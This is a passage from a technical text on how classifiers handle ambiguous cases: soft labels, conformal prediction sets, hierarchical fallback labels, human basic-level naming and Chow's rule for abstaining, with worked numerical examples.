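| Other CIFAR-10 images | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points, but cross-entropy fell by 29 percent on the CIFAR-10 images and by 38 percent on ImageNet-Far. The main benefit was much lower confidence in wrong answers. The networks' second choices also matched people's about 5 percent more often.

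In another comparison, the researchers took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them further on different kinds of label. For a network design called VGG, the cross-entropy against people's answers was 0.54 after more training on one-hot labels and 0.34 after training on soft labels. Single labels drawn at random from people's answers did almost as well, at 0.35. This is to be expected, because if $q_k$ is the share of people who chose class $k$, the average loss over random draws equals the loss on the soft label:

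$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[-\log p_y\big] = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

A network trained on these soft labels therefore learns to predict which label a randomly chosen person would click. A prediction split between two classes means that the person might choose either one, rather than that the thing belongs partly to both. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people's answers vary, and they note that people rarely make mistakes on sharp images when the classes don't overlap, so much of the disagreement is probably about what a blurry 32-by-32-pixel image shows. The participants also had to choose one label, so nobody could answer "both" or "half".

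Soft labels also complicate the testing of classifiers. Developers often check whether a network's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose that annotators split 60 to 40 on each of 100 images, and a network gives the majority's class a confidence of 0.6 every time. The network is right on all 100 images if the majority labels count as correct, so it seems far too cautious. If each label is instead drawn at random from the annotators' answers, the network is right about 60 times, which matches its confidence. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) uses such random draws because the standard measure has no single correct label to use when annotators disagree. It adds scores that penalize any departure from the full distribution of the annotators' answers.

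### Simulated annotators

Collecting fifty judgements per image is expensive. Spilz, Oppel and Munz (2026), in *Representing and Detecting Label Ambiguity in IMU-Based Exercise Evaluation*, simulated the annotators instead. Their system uses motion sensors to judge physiotherapy exercises that patients do at home, such as squats. Therapists' rules compare joint angles, distances and speeds with thresholds. In a deep squat, for example, the thigh must go below the horizontal, but raters differ slightly on where horizontal is.

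Spilz and colleagues therefore made 100 copies of the rules, each with slightly different thresholds. Angle thresholds, for instance, varied with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. If 70 copies put a squat in one class and 30 in another, the training targets are 0.7 and 0.3. The copies are much like the completions in Kamp and Partee's account, since each sets a sharp boundary in a different acceptable place. These targets come closer to "half of each" than the CIFAR-10 labels do, because every copy is applied to the same exact measurements and only the boundary varies.

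The researchers trained one network on these distributions and another on the most frequent class alone, using four exercises with roughly 600 to 760 repetitions each. The table gives F1 scores for naming the most frequent class. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

| Exercise | Trained on one class | Trained on distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Resisted foot lift | 0.92 | 0.92 |
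| Resisted gait simulation | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Deep squat | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Hurdle step | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Training on distributions helped more with finding borderline repetitions, which Spilz and colleagues defined as repetitions whose entropy exceeded a threshold. Over a wide range of thresholds, the F1 score for deep squats stayed near 0.8 with distributions and fell to about 0.4 without them. When the network also had to identify the two most relevant classes in the right order, the scores dropped by about 0.1 with distributions and 0.2 without, so the network trained on distributions could often identify which two classes a squat lay between.

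All these tests used simulated raters as the reference, and real raters agreed with them only loosely. Three to five people had scored each squat and hurdle step, and they had disagreed on only about 30 to 40 percent of the repetitions that divided the simulated raters. The small panels explain part of this mismatch. If 80 percent of all possible raters would give a squat one score and 20 percent another, three raters would still be unanimous about half the time. But the spread of the thresholds was also a guess, and nobody had asked the raters whether a repetition seemed borderline.

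### Hybrid butterflies

The offspring of two butterfly subspecies is a clearer case of "half of each" because its ancestry is known. *Building Machine Learning Challenges for Anomaly Detection in Science* (Campolongo, Chou and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to find such hybrids in photographs. The competition used two species of *Heliconius* that diverged about 12 million years ago. Both are poisonous, and where they live side by side they have evolved similar wing patterns, which helps predators learn to avoid them. Each species has many subspecies with different patterns, and the subspecies sometimes interbreed where their ranges meet.

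The training images came from one species, *H. erato*, and included hybrids of only one pair of subspecies. The test images added *erato* hybrids of other subspecies pairs. They also included the two subspecies of the second species, *H. melpomene*, that mimic the parents of the training hybrids, and hybrids between those two subspecies.

Ruan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection for Hybrid Butterfly Subspecies via Probability Filtering*, entered a system trained on 91 hybrids and 2,001 non-hybrids. It has one softmax output per subspecies. The target for a non-hybrid is 1 for its subspecies, and the target for a hybrid is 0.5 for each parent. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the highest and second-highest probabilities for a new butterfly, the system scores how likely it is to be a hybrid as

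$$A = \begin{cases} 1 - p_1 & \text{if } p_1 > 0.75 \\ p_1 + p_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A few invented outputs show how the rule behaves.

| Probabilities | Hybrid score |
|---|---|
| 0.76, 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.45, 0.45, and 0.10 spread over the rest | 0.90 |
| 0.10 for each of ten subspecies | 0.20 |

The score jumps from about 0.25 to 1 at the threshold, so a tiny change in the photograph can move a butterfly from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Below the threshold, a split of 0.75 to 0.25 scores as high as an even one, and higher than the nearly ideal split in the fourth row. The last row shows a worse problem. A butterfly that the network cannot classify at all scores lower than one that it is 76 percent sure is ordinary. Hybrids with unfamiliar patterns could easily produce such outputs.

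Ruan and colleagues compared their system with versions that ran a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between classes, on features from pretrained image networks. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), where 1 is a perfect ranking, and recall, the share of hybrids found.

| System | Trained hybrids, AUC | "Non-hybrid" column, AUC | Mimic hybrids, recall | Mimic hybrids, AUC |
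|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets of 0.5 with the scoring rule | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Support vector machine on BioCLIP features | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Support vector machine on DINOv2 features | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Ruan and colleagues are probably mistaken in describing the second column of results as non-hybrid cases. Campolongo's slides about the competition, *Anomaly Detection*, give scores of 0.06 and 0.14 for two baseline systems on *erato* hybrids of pairs missing from the training data. The low scores in the table look like the same measurement. The slides use the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guessing scores about the same as the share of hybrids in the test. A score of 0.21 may therefore be better than chance, but it is still poor.

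If that is right, the system learned to recognize one particular hybrid, and did fairly well on its mimic, but didn't learn what hybrids in general look like. The 0.5 targets may have worked like an extra class encoded with two outputs. The comparison doesn't show that these targets helped with the mimic, since the support vector machine on DINOv2 features did equally well without them.

A hybrid has half its ancestry from each parent, but Campolongo and colleagues point out that its wings may resemble one parent's, look intermediate or show a new pattern. When one parent's traits dominate, a target of 0.5 for each parent trains the network to predict an equal split that isn't visible in the photograph.

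### Prediction sets

A system can also return several labels when it is uncertain, such as {pedestrian, cyclist}. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the correct label with a chosen probability. The common version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained classifier.

1. Set aside $n$ labelled images that the classifier did not see in training, and choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$.
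2. For each of these calibration images, note the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.
3. Sort these numbers and take the one in position $\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$, counting from the smallest, as the threshold $\tau$. The brackets mean rounding down.
4. For a new image, return every class with a probability of at least $\tau$.

Suppose there are nine calibration images, the error rate is 0.2, and the classifier gives the correct labels these probabilities:

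$$0.15,\ 0.41,\ 0.62,\ 0.74,\ 0.81,\ 0.88,\ 0.90,\ 0.93,\ 0.96$$

Since $0.2 \times 10 = 2$, the threshold is the second-smallest number, 0.41. The person walking a bicycle who got 0.51 for pedestrian and 0.42 for cyclist receives both labels. Someone with 0.95 for pedestrian receives only that label. An image with no probability above 0.30 receives an empty set.

The guarantee follows from counting the ten numbers, including the new image's. If all ten images come from the same source in no special order, the new image's number is equally likely to have any rank. The set misses the correct label only when that number is one of the two smallest, which has a probability of 2 in 10. So the set contains the correct label at least 80 percent of the time however bad the classifier is, though a bad classifier produces larger sets.

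This is an average over all cases, so it can hide failures on unusual ones. If people walking bicycles make up 2 percent of road users, a system could cover none of them and 92 percent of everyone else, and still reach 90 percent overall. Developers can calculate a separate threshold for each class, but this needs more calibration data and gives larger sets. It also doesn't help with people walking bicycles if they have no class of their own.

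The sets don't solve the problem with softmax either. A mattress with probabilities of 0.499 each for pedestrian and cyclist would also receive both labels. Under the guarantee, {pedestrian, cyclist} means that the one correct label is probably in the set, not that both labels apply.

### When there is no single correct label

The guarantee assumes that each image has one correct label. In practice, that label is usually the annotators' majority choice, so the guarantee covers only that majority label. For a person walking a bicycle, a set containing only "pedestrian" counts as a complete success even if 40 percent of annotators chose "cyclist".

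Stutz and colleagues proposed a remedy called Monte Carlo conformal prediction. They draw $m$ labels for each calibration image at random, in proportion to the annotators' answers, and enter the image once with each label. In the example above, suppose that the image with 0.74 shows a person walking a bicycle. Six of ten annotators chose pedestrian, four chose cyclist, and the classifier gave cyclist 0.22. Ordinary calibration uses only the 0.74. With $m = 10$, and draws that happen to match the votes, the image contributes six copies of 0.74 and four of 0.22. If the annotators agreed on the other eight images, each contributes ten identical copies. The threshold is now in position

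$$\lfloor \alpha m (n+1) \rfloor - m + 1 = 20 - 10 + 1 = 11$$

among the 90 numbers. The ten smallest are copies of 0.15, so the eleventh is 0.22, and the threshold drops from 0.41 to 0.22. A new image with 0.70 for pedestrian and 0.25 for cyclist would now receive both labels instead of one.

The main test used photographs of 1,949 skin cases and 419 possible conditions. Dermatologists had ranked the conditions they considered plausible for each case, and Stutz and colleagues turned the rankings into weights that sum to one. The target was for the prediction sets to contain 73 percent of this weight. Ordinary calibration on the top-weighted condition reached only 62 percent. The Monte Carlo version reached the target on average, but the sets grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. The larger sets can be important because the smaller ones sometimes left out conditions the dermatologists had listed,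 such as melanoma.

Even so, the method doesn't guarantee that a set contains every label that applies. If a case has two equally plausible labels, a set with one of them counts as half covered, and other cases can make up the difference. Stutz and colleagues show this with the overlaid digits, where they gave each of an image's two digits a weight of 0.5. This treats an image that is fully both digits as if it were one or the other. The sets reached their 90 percent target overall, but in one of the published examples the set contains only one of the two digits. The set for a person walking a bicycle could omit a label in the same way.

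The proven guarantee is also weaker when $m$ is more than 1, because copies of the same image are not independent. For a 90 percent target, the proof guarantees only 80 percent, although the sets came close to 90 percent in experiments. Stutz and colleagues nearly close this gap by setting aside more calibration data. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) restores the full guarantee by using e-values, a different measure of evidence that remains valid when averaged over dependent draws.

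A simpler solution is to make a separate set from each of the $m$ rounds of draws and combine the sets. Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,256 images of galaxies in *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*. Astronomers divide these galaxies into two types by the shape of the lobes that their jets produce. A few are compound entities, with a different type of lobe on each side, and the researchers put them in a third class, "hybrid". There were only 34 hybrids, so the calibration set contained about four.

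Several annotators said that when an image was too coarse to judge, they chose the second type by default, because distant galaxies bright enough to detect are usually of that type. Galaxies that left everyone unsure could therefore get unanimous labels, which left the method no disagreement to use. The sets were also unstable. Nearly all of them contained one class at a target of 84 percent, but many contained two or three at 85 percent. The size of a galaxy's set correlated at only 0.30 with the entropy of the annotators' answers. Walls and colleagues suggest asking annotators how confident they are and weighting their answers by it.

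Monte Carlo calibration samples from the labels given to each case, so it needs more than one label per case. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026), which applies prediction sets to language models, uses it when several labels are available and ordinary calibration otherwise. To show why a model's own probabilities are not enough, the paper gives the example of Qwen3-14B, which assigned one class a probability close to 1 when asked to predict review scores.

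Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, use conformal prediction to output a set of probability distributions instead of a set of labels. For a person walking a bicycle, the set might contain every distribution that gives "pedestrian" a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, which would mean that annotators are likely to be evenly divided. For an unfamiliar object, the range might run from 0 to 1, meaning that the system cannot predict how annotators would divide. The label set {pedestrian, cyclist} does not distinguish these cases. Label sets are also awkward for software that requires one answer, so some developers restrict them to the branches of a class hierarchy, where one broader label can stand for the whole set.

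## Falling back to a broader label

A single broader label can cover both possibilities in a set such as {pedestrian, cyclist}. People use such a label when they call a distant shape "some kind of bird". A classifier can do the same if its developers arrange the classes in a hierarchy, with broader classes above specific ones.

### Adding up probabilities in a class tree

The specific classes are the *leaves* of the tree. Each broader class is a *node* that contains all the leaves below it, and the *root* at the top contains everything. An ordinary classifier gives probabilities only to leaves, so the system calculates the probability of a node $v$ by adding up its leaves, $L(v)$:

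$$p_v = \sum_{k \in L(v)} p_k$$

It then reports the most specific node whose probability passes a threshold.

Suppose a classifier assigns a person walking a bicycle probabilities of 0.42 for pedestrian, 0.38 for cyclist, 0.15 for car and 0.05 for other. If the threshold is 0.75, no leaf passes. If pedestrian and cyclist share the parent "vulnerable road user", the system reports that parent, which has a probability of 0.80. If cyclist and car instead share the parent "vehicle", that parent has a probability of only 0.53, so the system can report only the root, which has a probability of 1 and is true of everything.

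The image and the network are the same in both cases, and both trees are reasonable. The first groups road users by how badly a collision would hurt them, and the second by whether they have wheels. A fallback label helps when the classes the network confuses are in the same branch, so a compound entity with parts from two branches is a hard case.

When the branch does fit, the broader label has an advantage over a choice between the leaves, because it doesn't depend on where the annotators drew the line. "Vulnerable road user" is true of the person with the bicycle whether that person counts as a pedestrian or a cyclist under their rule.

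Adding probabilities can also hide a lack of evidence. The mattress that got 0.499 each for pedestrian and cyclist would be labeled a vulnerable road user with a probability of 0.998. No threshold on the sum would catch this, so a system that uses fallback labels still needs a separate test for foreign objects.

### Trading accuracy for specificity

A system that always answered with the root would never be wrong, so accuracy can't be its only goal. In 2012, Deng, Krause and colleagues, in *Hedging Your Bets*, proposed that a classifier should give as much information as it can while keeping its accuracy above a chosen level. They measured the information in a correct answer $v$ in bits, where $|L|$ is the number of leaves in the whole tree:

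$$r_v = \log_2 |L| - \log_2 |L(v)|$$

In the four-class example, a leaf is worth 2 bits, "vulnerable road user" is worth 1 and the root is worth 0. The DARTS method reports the node with the highest value of $(r_v + \lambda)\,p_v$. Here $\lambda$ is a bonus for being right at any level, so raising it favors broad nodes, which are more likely to be right.

| $\lambda$ | Pedestrian | Vulnerable road user | Root | Answer |
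|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.00 | pedestrian |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.60 | 1.00 | vulnerable road user |
| 5 | 2.94 | 4.80 | 5.00 | root |

DARTS searches for the value of $\lambda$ that gives the required accuracy on held-out images.

Deng and colleagues tested DARTS on 1,000 ImageNet classes, where their conventional classifier was right 41.5 percent of the time. With a 90 percent accuracy target, DARTS gave a specific class for 28 percent of the images, a broader class for 55 percent and the root for 17 percent. Image classifiers have improved a lot since then, but the results show how much information a system can still give users when it usually can't identify the exact class.

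Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of straddling entities. On a smaller set of classes, they removed five, including ambulance and German shepherd, from both the training images and the tree. A conventional classifier must be wrong about every image of a missing class, but DARTS still chose a correct broader class for a substantial share of these images. They also tested a few pictures of unusual objects. Where the conventional classifier labeled objects "bobsled" and "pheasant", DARTS used "vehicle" and "animal". These pictures were selected, so they illustrate the idea without showing how often it works.

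### Climbing the tree

More recent work treats the fallback label as a partial refusal to answer. In *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024) describe a brain scan for which a network assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three malignant tumor types. A system that can only name a type or decline would decline, although the network is 99 percent sure that the tumor is malignant. A system with a class tree can report "malignant", which is what the doctors most urgently need to know.

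Their preferred rule, Climbing, starts at the most likely leaf and moves up one parent at a time until the node's probability reaches the threshold. They compare it with Max-Coverage, which picks the most specific node anywhere in the tree whose probability reaches the threshold.

The two rules differ in the tree with the "vehicle" node. At a threshold of 0.4, both answer "pedestrian". At 0.5, Max-Coverage answers "vehicle" because that node has a probability of 0.53, even though the most likely leaf, "pedestrian", is outside it. If "pedestrian" is correct, raising the threshold has turned a right answer into a wrong one. Climbing instead goes from "pedestrian" straight to the root at 0.5. It can never turn a right answer into a wrong one by moving up, because each node on its path contains the one before.

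To compare rules, Goren and colleagues plot risk against coverage at every threshold. Risk is the share of answers that don't contain the correct leaf. The coverage of a node $v$ measures how specific it is:

$$\text{coverage}(v) = 1 - \frac{\log |L(v)|}{\log |L|}$$

A leaf has a coverage of 1, the root has 0, and "vulnerable road user", which contains two of the four leaves, has 0.5. One large image network had a risk of 0.13 when it always named a leaf. With a threshold of 0.77, its risk fell to 0.04 and its average coverage to 0.8.

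A smaller area under this curve is better. Across 1,115 networks trained on ImageNet, the area for Climbing was on average 14.9 percent smaller than for a rule that answers with either a leaf or the root. Max-Coverage improved on that rule by 6.9 percent. For six networks trained to recognize species of plants and animals, Climbing improved on it by 23.9 percent.

Developers can choose the threshold from labelled calibration images. For each image, they find the lowest threshold at which Climbing's answer would be correct. In the running example with the "vulnerable road user" tree, this threshold is zero if the correct label is pedestrian and just above 0.42 if it is cyclist. If the correct label is car, the threshold is just above 0.80, because only the root is correct. The developers sort the thresholds from all $n$ images in ascending order and, for a target accuracy of $1 - \alpha$,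 use the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

With 5,000 calibration images and a 90 percent target, the new method's accuracy missed the target by an average of 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.73 for DARTS. At a 99 percent target, the new method gave much more specific answers, with an average coverage of 0.40, compared with 0.22 for DARTS. As with prediction sets, the accuracy guarantee applies only to the label that the annotators chose.

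The gains also depend on how the network was trained. The largest came from CLIP models with an added classification layer, where the area under the curve shrank by more than 40 percent in some cases. Goren and colleagues suggest that this may be because learning from captions teaches a network broader concepts, or because CLIP saw far more data. The first explanation would fit the finding by Muttenthaler and colleagues that ordinary classifiers represent broad relations between classes poorly. If a network's second choice for a lizard is a fruit, adding up the probabilities under "animal" won't help much.

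### Several nodes instead of one

Two recent methods combine class hierarchies with split conformal prediction, so that the answer contains the correct label with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) starts with a version that returns a single node of the hierarchy.

For each calibration image, the algorithm climbs from the most likely leaf until it reaches a node that contains the correct label. It records that node's probability, minus a random fraction of the probability gained in the last step. It sets the threshold to a high quantile of the recorded numbers. For a new image, the algorithm climbs until the probability reaches the threshold, then randomly either keeps that node or steps back down to the previous one.

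The algorithm needs the random step because probability rises in jumps as it climbs to broader labels. Without that step, its answers on CIFAR-10 were far too broad. It returned all ten classes every time, while the random version returned 3.9 on average and still met its 90 percent target. But randomness is awkward for a car, because the same image can get different answers. In the running example, with a threshold of 0.75, the system would answer "vulnerable road user" about 87 percent of the time and "pedestrian" the rest.

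The single-node version also does badly when the likely classes are in different branches. Mortier and colleagues show a photograph of *Lotus corniculatus*, a yellow wildflower, for which the algorithm returned the root, which covers all 1,000 plant species. A second version, which can return up to three nodes, returned three species, all with yellow flowers but from different plant families. The network had confused these species because they look alike, but they are in different branches because the taxonomy groups plants by descent.

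This second version adds classes from most to least probable. After each addition, it finds the smallest group that includes all the classes added so far and can be described with the permitted number of nodes. It stops when the group's probability reaches the threshold, again with a random step. In the tree where cyclist and car are both vehicles, with two nodes allowed and no random step, a threshold of 0.75 gives {pedestrian, cyclist}, which has a probability of 0.80. A threshold of 0.90 gives {pedestrian, vehicle}, which has a probability of 0.95. With only one node allowed, the result would be the root at both thresholds.

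The table shows the average number of classes an answer covered when the target was 90 percent. The last column is for a standard conformal method that ignores the hierarchy.

| Dataset | Classes in total | One node | Up to three nodes | Any set of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 256 | 44.7 | 20.3 | 3.6 |
| PlantCLEF 2015 (plants) | 1,000 | 520.9 | 389.7 | 44.1 |

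Sets limited to three nodes nearly match the unrestricted sets on CIFAR-10 but fall far short on the plants, where the network named the right species only 42 percent of the time. However, describing an unrestricted set of plants took about 40 nodes on average, which is too many for a usable answer.

Den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, let the user set a price for each kind of vagueness. Their method looks for the set of nodes $N$ with the lowest cost:

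$$|N| + \beta\,|L(N)|$$

Here $|N|$ is the number of nodes, $|L(N)|$ is the number of leaves they cover, and $\beta$ is the penalty for covering one more leaf. In the tree with the "vehicle" node, {pedestrian, cyclist} has a total penalty of $2 + 2\beta$ and the root has $1 + 4\beta$, so the pair has the lower penalty when $\beta$ is above 0.5 and the root does when it is below. In the other tree, "vulnerable road user" has a penalty of $1 + 2\beta$, which is always lower than the pair's.

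The algorithm first lists ways to divide the hierarchy into nodes that together cover every leaf, with no node above another. Each division yields a candidate answer, and the algorithm returns the one with the lowest penalty. Choosing an answer after seeing the candidates would normally break the conformal guarantee, so the algorithm scores each calibration image by its worst result across all the divisions. This makes the threshold strict enough that all the candidates simultaneously contain the correct label with the chosen probability, so the returned answer does too.

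This method also lets a class have two parents. A developer can put "cyclist" under both "vulnerable road user" and "vehicle" instead of choosing between the two trees. The broader nodes then have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.53, which sum to more than one because "cyclist" counts toward both.

On ImageNet, with a target of 98 percent, den Hengst and colleagues found a clear trade-off.

| Method | Average nodes in the answer | Average classes covered |
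|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal sets | 11.04 | 11.04 |
| Hierarchical sets | 3.73 | 85.85 |
| One node that contains the ordinary set | 1.00 | 344.69 |

The hierarchical answers are shorter but cover almost eight times as many classes. Whether people prefer them is still unclear. The researchers compared 500 pairs of answers themselves and chose the hierarchical one 57 percent of the time for text and 71 percent for images, but they acknowledge that they could tell which method had produced each answer.

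A few nodes are therefore much better than one for an entity that crosses branches. However, the answer no longer has a single name, and software that receives {pedestrian, vehicle} must plan for both.

### The level at which people name things

People can also choose a broad name over a specific one, but they rarely do. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) asked students to name pictures of 54 objects, such as a kitchen chair and a sports car. Each object had a specific name ("kitchen chair"), a middle one ("chair") and a broad one ("furniture"). In one condition, each picture in a student's packet came from a different broad category, so "vehicle" would have been enough to pick out the car.

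The condition made no difference. In each one, students gave about 540 names, of which at least 530 were at the middle level and at most one was broad. The students knew the broad names, since others from the same group made no mistakes when asked whether these names applied to the pictures. Rosch and colleagues call the middle level *basic*. For living things, this level turned out to be "bird", "fish" and "tree" rather than "sparrow" or "maple".

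They explain the preference by how well an object's attributes indicate its category. If $A_c$ is the set of attributes of category $c$, its *cue validity* is the sum

$$V(c) = \sum_{a \in A_c} P(c \mid a)$$

Pieces of furniture have few attributes in common, so the sum for "furniture" is small. Kitchen chairs have many, but they share most of them with other chairs, so each attribute is weak evidence for "kitchen chair". The sum is largest for "chair", because chairs have many attributes in common and those attributes are better evidence for the label.

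Rosch and colleagues note that cue validity is not a probability. If it were, the most inclusive category would always score highest, for the same reason that the root of a label tree always passes the threshold. DARTS and Climbing therefore need a separate measure of specificity, and both use one that counts leaves. A node with two leaves gets the same score whether its members have nearly everything in common or almost nothing. Rosch's work suggests basing the reward on the attributes that a node's members share instead. DARTS could do this without changing its algorithm, since it accepts any non-negative reward.

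Atypical members of a category are an exception to the basic-level preference. Pierre Jolicoeur, Mark Gluck and Stephen Kosslyn showed in 1984 that people tend to give them more specific names, such as "penguin" rather than "bird". Gregory Murphy and Hiram Brownell explained in 1985 that this happens because people prefer names that are both informative and distinctive. Unlike a sparrow, which looks much like other small birds, a penguin looks like few other birds, so its specific name is as distinctive as a basic-level name.

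A label tree does the opposite and gives atypical things a broader label. A network that has seen few penguins will probably spread its probability over several birds, so the system will fall back to "bird" or "animal". People who see someone pushing a bicycle would probably also use a more specific label, such as "a person walking a bike". If such cases are common enough to collect examples of, adding a leaf for them may be more useful than improving the fallback. Fallback labels are better suited to rare things that nobody has a name for.

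The preferred level also depends on the viewer's expertise. Rosch and colleagues had noticed that an airplane mechanic among their participants answered questions about airplanes differently from the others. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) followed this up in *Object Categories and Expertise* and found that experts identify things in their own field as quickly by specific names as by basic ones. A label tree that suits the general public may therefore be too coarse for a botanist.

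Vision-language models can describe an image in any words, so they are not restricted to a fixed tree of labels. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) showed 28,250 images from 565 everyday categories to two open models from 2024 and asked for the main subject "in minimal words". The basic-level name appeared in 60 percent of answers from Llama 3.2 Vision and 52 percent from Molmo. When the prompt told the models to answer as experts, the figures fell to 54 and 49 percent. Human experts also use basic-level names less often.

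This is weak evidence that the models have a human-like basic level. The researchers searched each answer for the dataset's category name, so they counted synonyms and plain mistakes as failures, along with names that were too broad or too specific. Rosch's students used basic names about 98 percent of the time, but their answers were scored by hand and covered far fewer categories. The fall under the expert prompt might have happened partly because the prompt made the models use some of their 30-token limit to introduce themselves. Sawyer and colleagues didn't separate typical from atypical members, so we don't know whether the models would name a penguin more specifically than a sparrow.

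### A car seat is a chair but not furniture

A label tree assumes that whatever belongs to a class also belongs to every class above it. People's categories don't always work like this. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, asked 20 students whether various objects were chairs, whether chairs were furniture, and whether the objects were furniture. All 20 said that chairs were furniture. Ten said that a car seat was a chair but not furniture, and eight said it was both.

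Other examples were more lopsided. In a second experiment, 14 of the 15 people who counted clocks as furniture said that Big Ben was a clock but not furniture. Such failures made up 22 percent of the relevant cases in the first experiment and 21.2 percent in the second. Hampton picked the objects to produce such failures, so the figures don't show how common they are in ordinary life.

Some of the cases could come from words with two senses, as when people call a rocky ledge a shelf. Hampton reasoned that people who kept to one sense would then reject the object at both levels. He checked the 44 objects that had divided people most. Among the answers consistent with class inclusion, 230 rejected the object at both levels and 232 accepted it at both. Double meanings could account for only about half of these objects.

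His own explanation is that people take "chairs are furniture" to mean that chairs are typically furniture. Chairs resemble furniture in some ways, such as having legs and being found in homes. Car seats resemble chairs in other ways, such as having a back and being for sitting on. So two steps, each based on a good resemblance, can lead to a category that the object hardly resembles. The participants didn't seem to mind the exceptions. In the second experiment, they rated statements like "clocks are furniture" again after judging the objects, and were just as confident as before.

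The addition rule cannot produce this pattern, because a parent's probability is never lower than its child's. If a network gives a car seat 0.7 for "chair", "furniture" gets at least 0.7, and Climbing may report "furniture" as the safer answer, though many people would call it the worse one. The same thing can happen if "cyclist" is under "vehicle". Somebody who half accepts that a person walking a bicycle is a cyclist may flatly deny that the person is a vehicle, but all of the probability for "cyclist" still counts towards "vehicle".

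One alternative is to train a separate yes-or-no output for each node. Deng and colleagues dismissed a method of this kind as fundamentally flawed, because nobody can be more confident that something is a dog than that it is an animal. Their argument holds for dogs and malignant tumors, where the broader class contains the narrower one by definition. But Hampton's participants were more confident that some items belonged to a narrower class, within furniture, than that they were furniture.

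A developer can also guarantee inclusion by defining "furniture" as the union of the leaves below it. The arithmetic is then sound, but the label no longer has its usual meaning, which can mislead anyone who draws the ordinary conclusions from it. A safer name would describe the union, such as "pedestrian or cyclist".

### What the broader label has to support

A broader label is useful if the predictions people or software draw from it hold for everything it might cover. "Vulnerable road user" meets this standard fairly well. Driving software that receives this label for someone can predict that the person has no protective shell and may change direction suddenly, so the car should slow down and leave plenty of room. The software can't predict a walking speed, because cyclists are several times faster, so it should plan for the whole range of speeds.

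"Vehicle" is a worse label for the person walking a bicycle, even if it is technically defensible. It implies something travelling along the lane with the traffic, while this person may be crossing the lane.

"Other" supports almost no prediction, since its members have nothing in common except that they didn't fit elsewhere. Software may still attach an assumption to it, as the test car in Tempe did when it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. A system tuned on the usual measures of specificity gets more credit for "other" than for "vulnerable road user", the label that would make the car slow down. "Other" is a leaf in the four-class tree, so it scores 2 bits and has a coverage of 1, whereas "vulnerable road user" scores 1 bit and has a coverage of 0.5.

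## Declining to give a label

Abstaining makes sense only if passing a case on does less harm than the mistakes it prevents would. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognize printed characters, published the standard analysis of this trade-off in 1957 and 1970.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct label costs nothing, a wrong label costs 1 and abstaining costs $r$. A system that gives class $k$ is wrong with probability $1 - p_k$, so the label's expected cost is

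$$0 \times p_k + 1 \times (1 - p_k) = 1 - p_k$$

This is lowest for the most likely class. Abstaining costs $r$ whatever the correct class is, so the system should abstain when

$$1 - p_{\max} > r$$

The person walking a bicycle got 0.42 for pedestrian, 0.38 for cyclist, 0.15 for car and 0.05 for other, so the best label has an expected loss of 0.58. If the loss $r$ for a human check is 0.3, the system should abstain. If $r$ is 0.7, the system should answer "pedestrian", even though that is more likely to be wrong than right. With four classes, the top probability is never below 0.25, so a system that follows the rule never abstains once $r$ reaches 0.75.

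In this form, the rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a car leaves plenty of room for both pedestrians and cyclists, the loss from confusing the two might be only 0.2. The expected loss from answering "pedestrian" is then $0.38 \times 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.276$, so the system should answer rather than check when the loss from checking is 0.3.

The rule also needs accurate probabilities. Detavernier and De Bock (2026) point out in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* that $1 - p_{\max}$ is the true chance of an error only if the classifier has learned exactly how classes and features occur together in the cases it meets. They therefore also measure how much one can alter a model before its answer changes. On a range of standard datasets, this measure sometimes identified unreliable answers better than the usual uncertainty measures, and combining the two could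 work better still.

### Coverage and selective risk

*Coverage* is the share of inputs that a system labels, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those inputs. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk. The table shows this for five invented images, ordered by confidence.

| Confidence | Label | Coverage with the threshold here | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
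| 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 0.60 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.42 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

A plot of the last column against the one before it is a *risk-coverage curve*. The area under it is roughly the average of the five risks, here about 20 percent. If the two wrong labels had been the two with the lowest confidence, the average would have been 13 percent.

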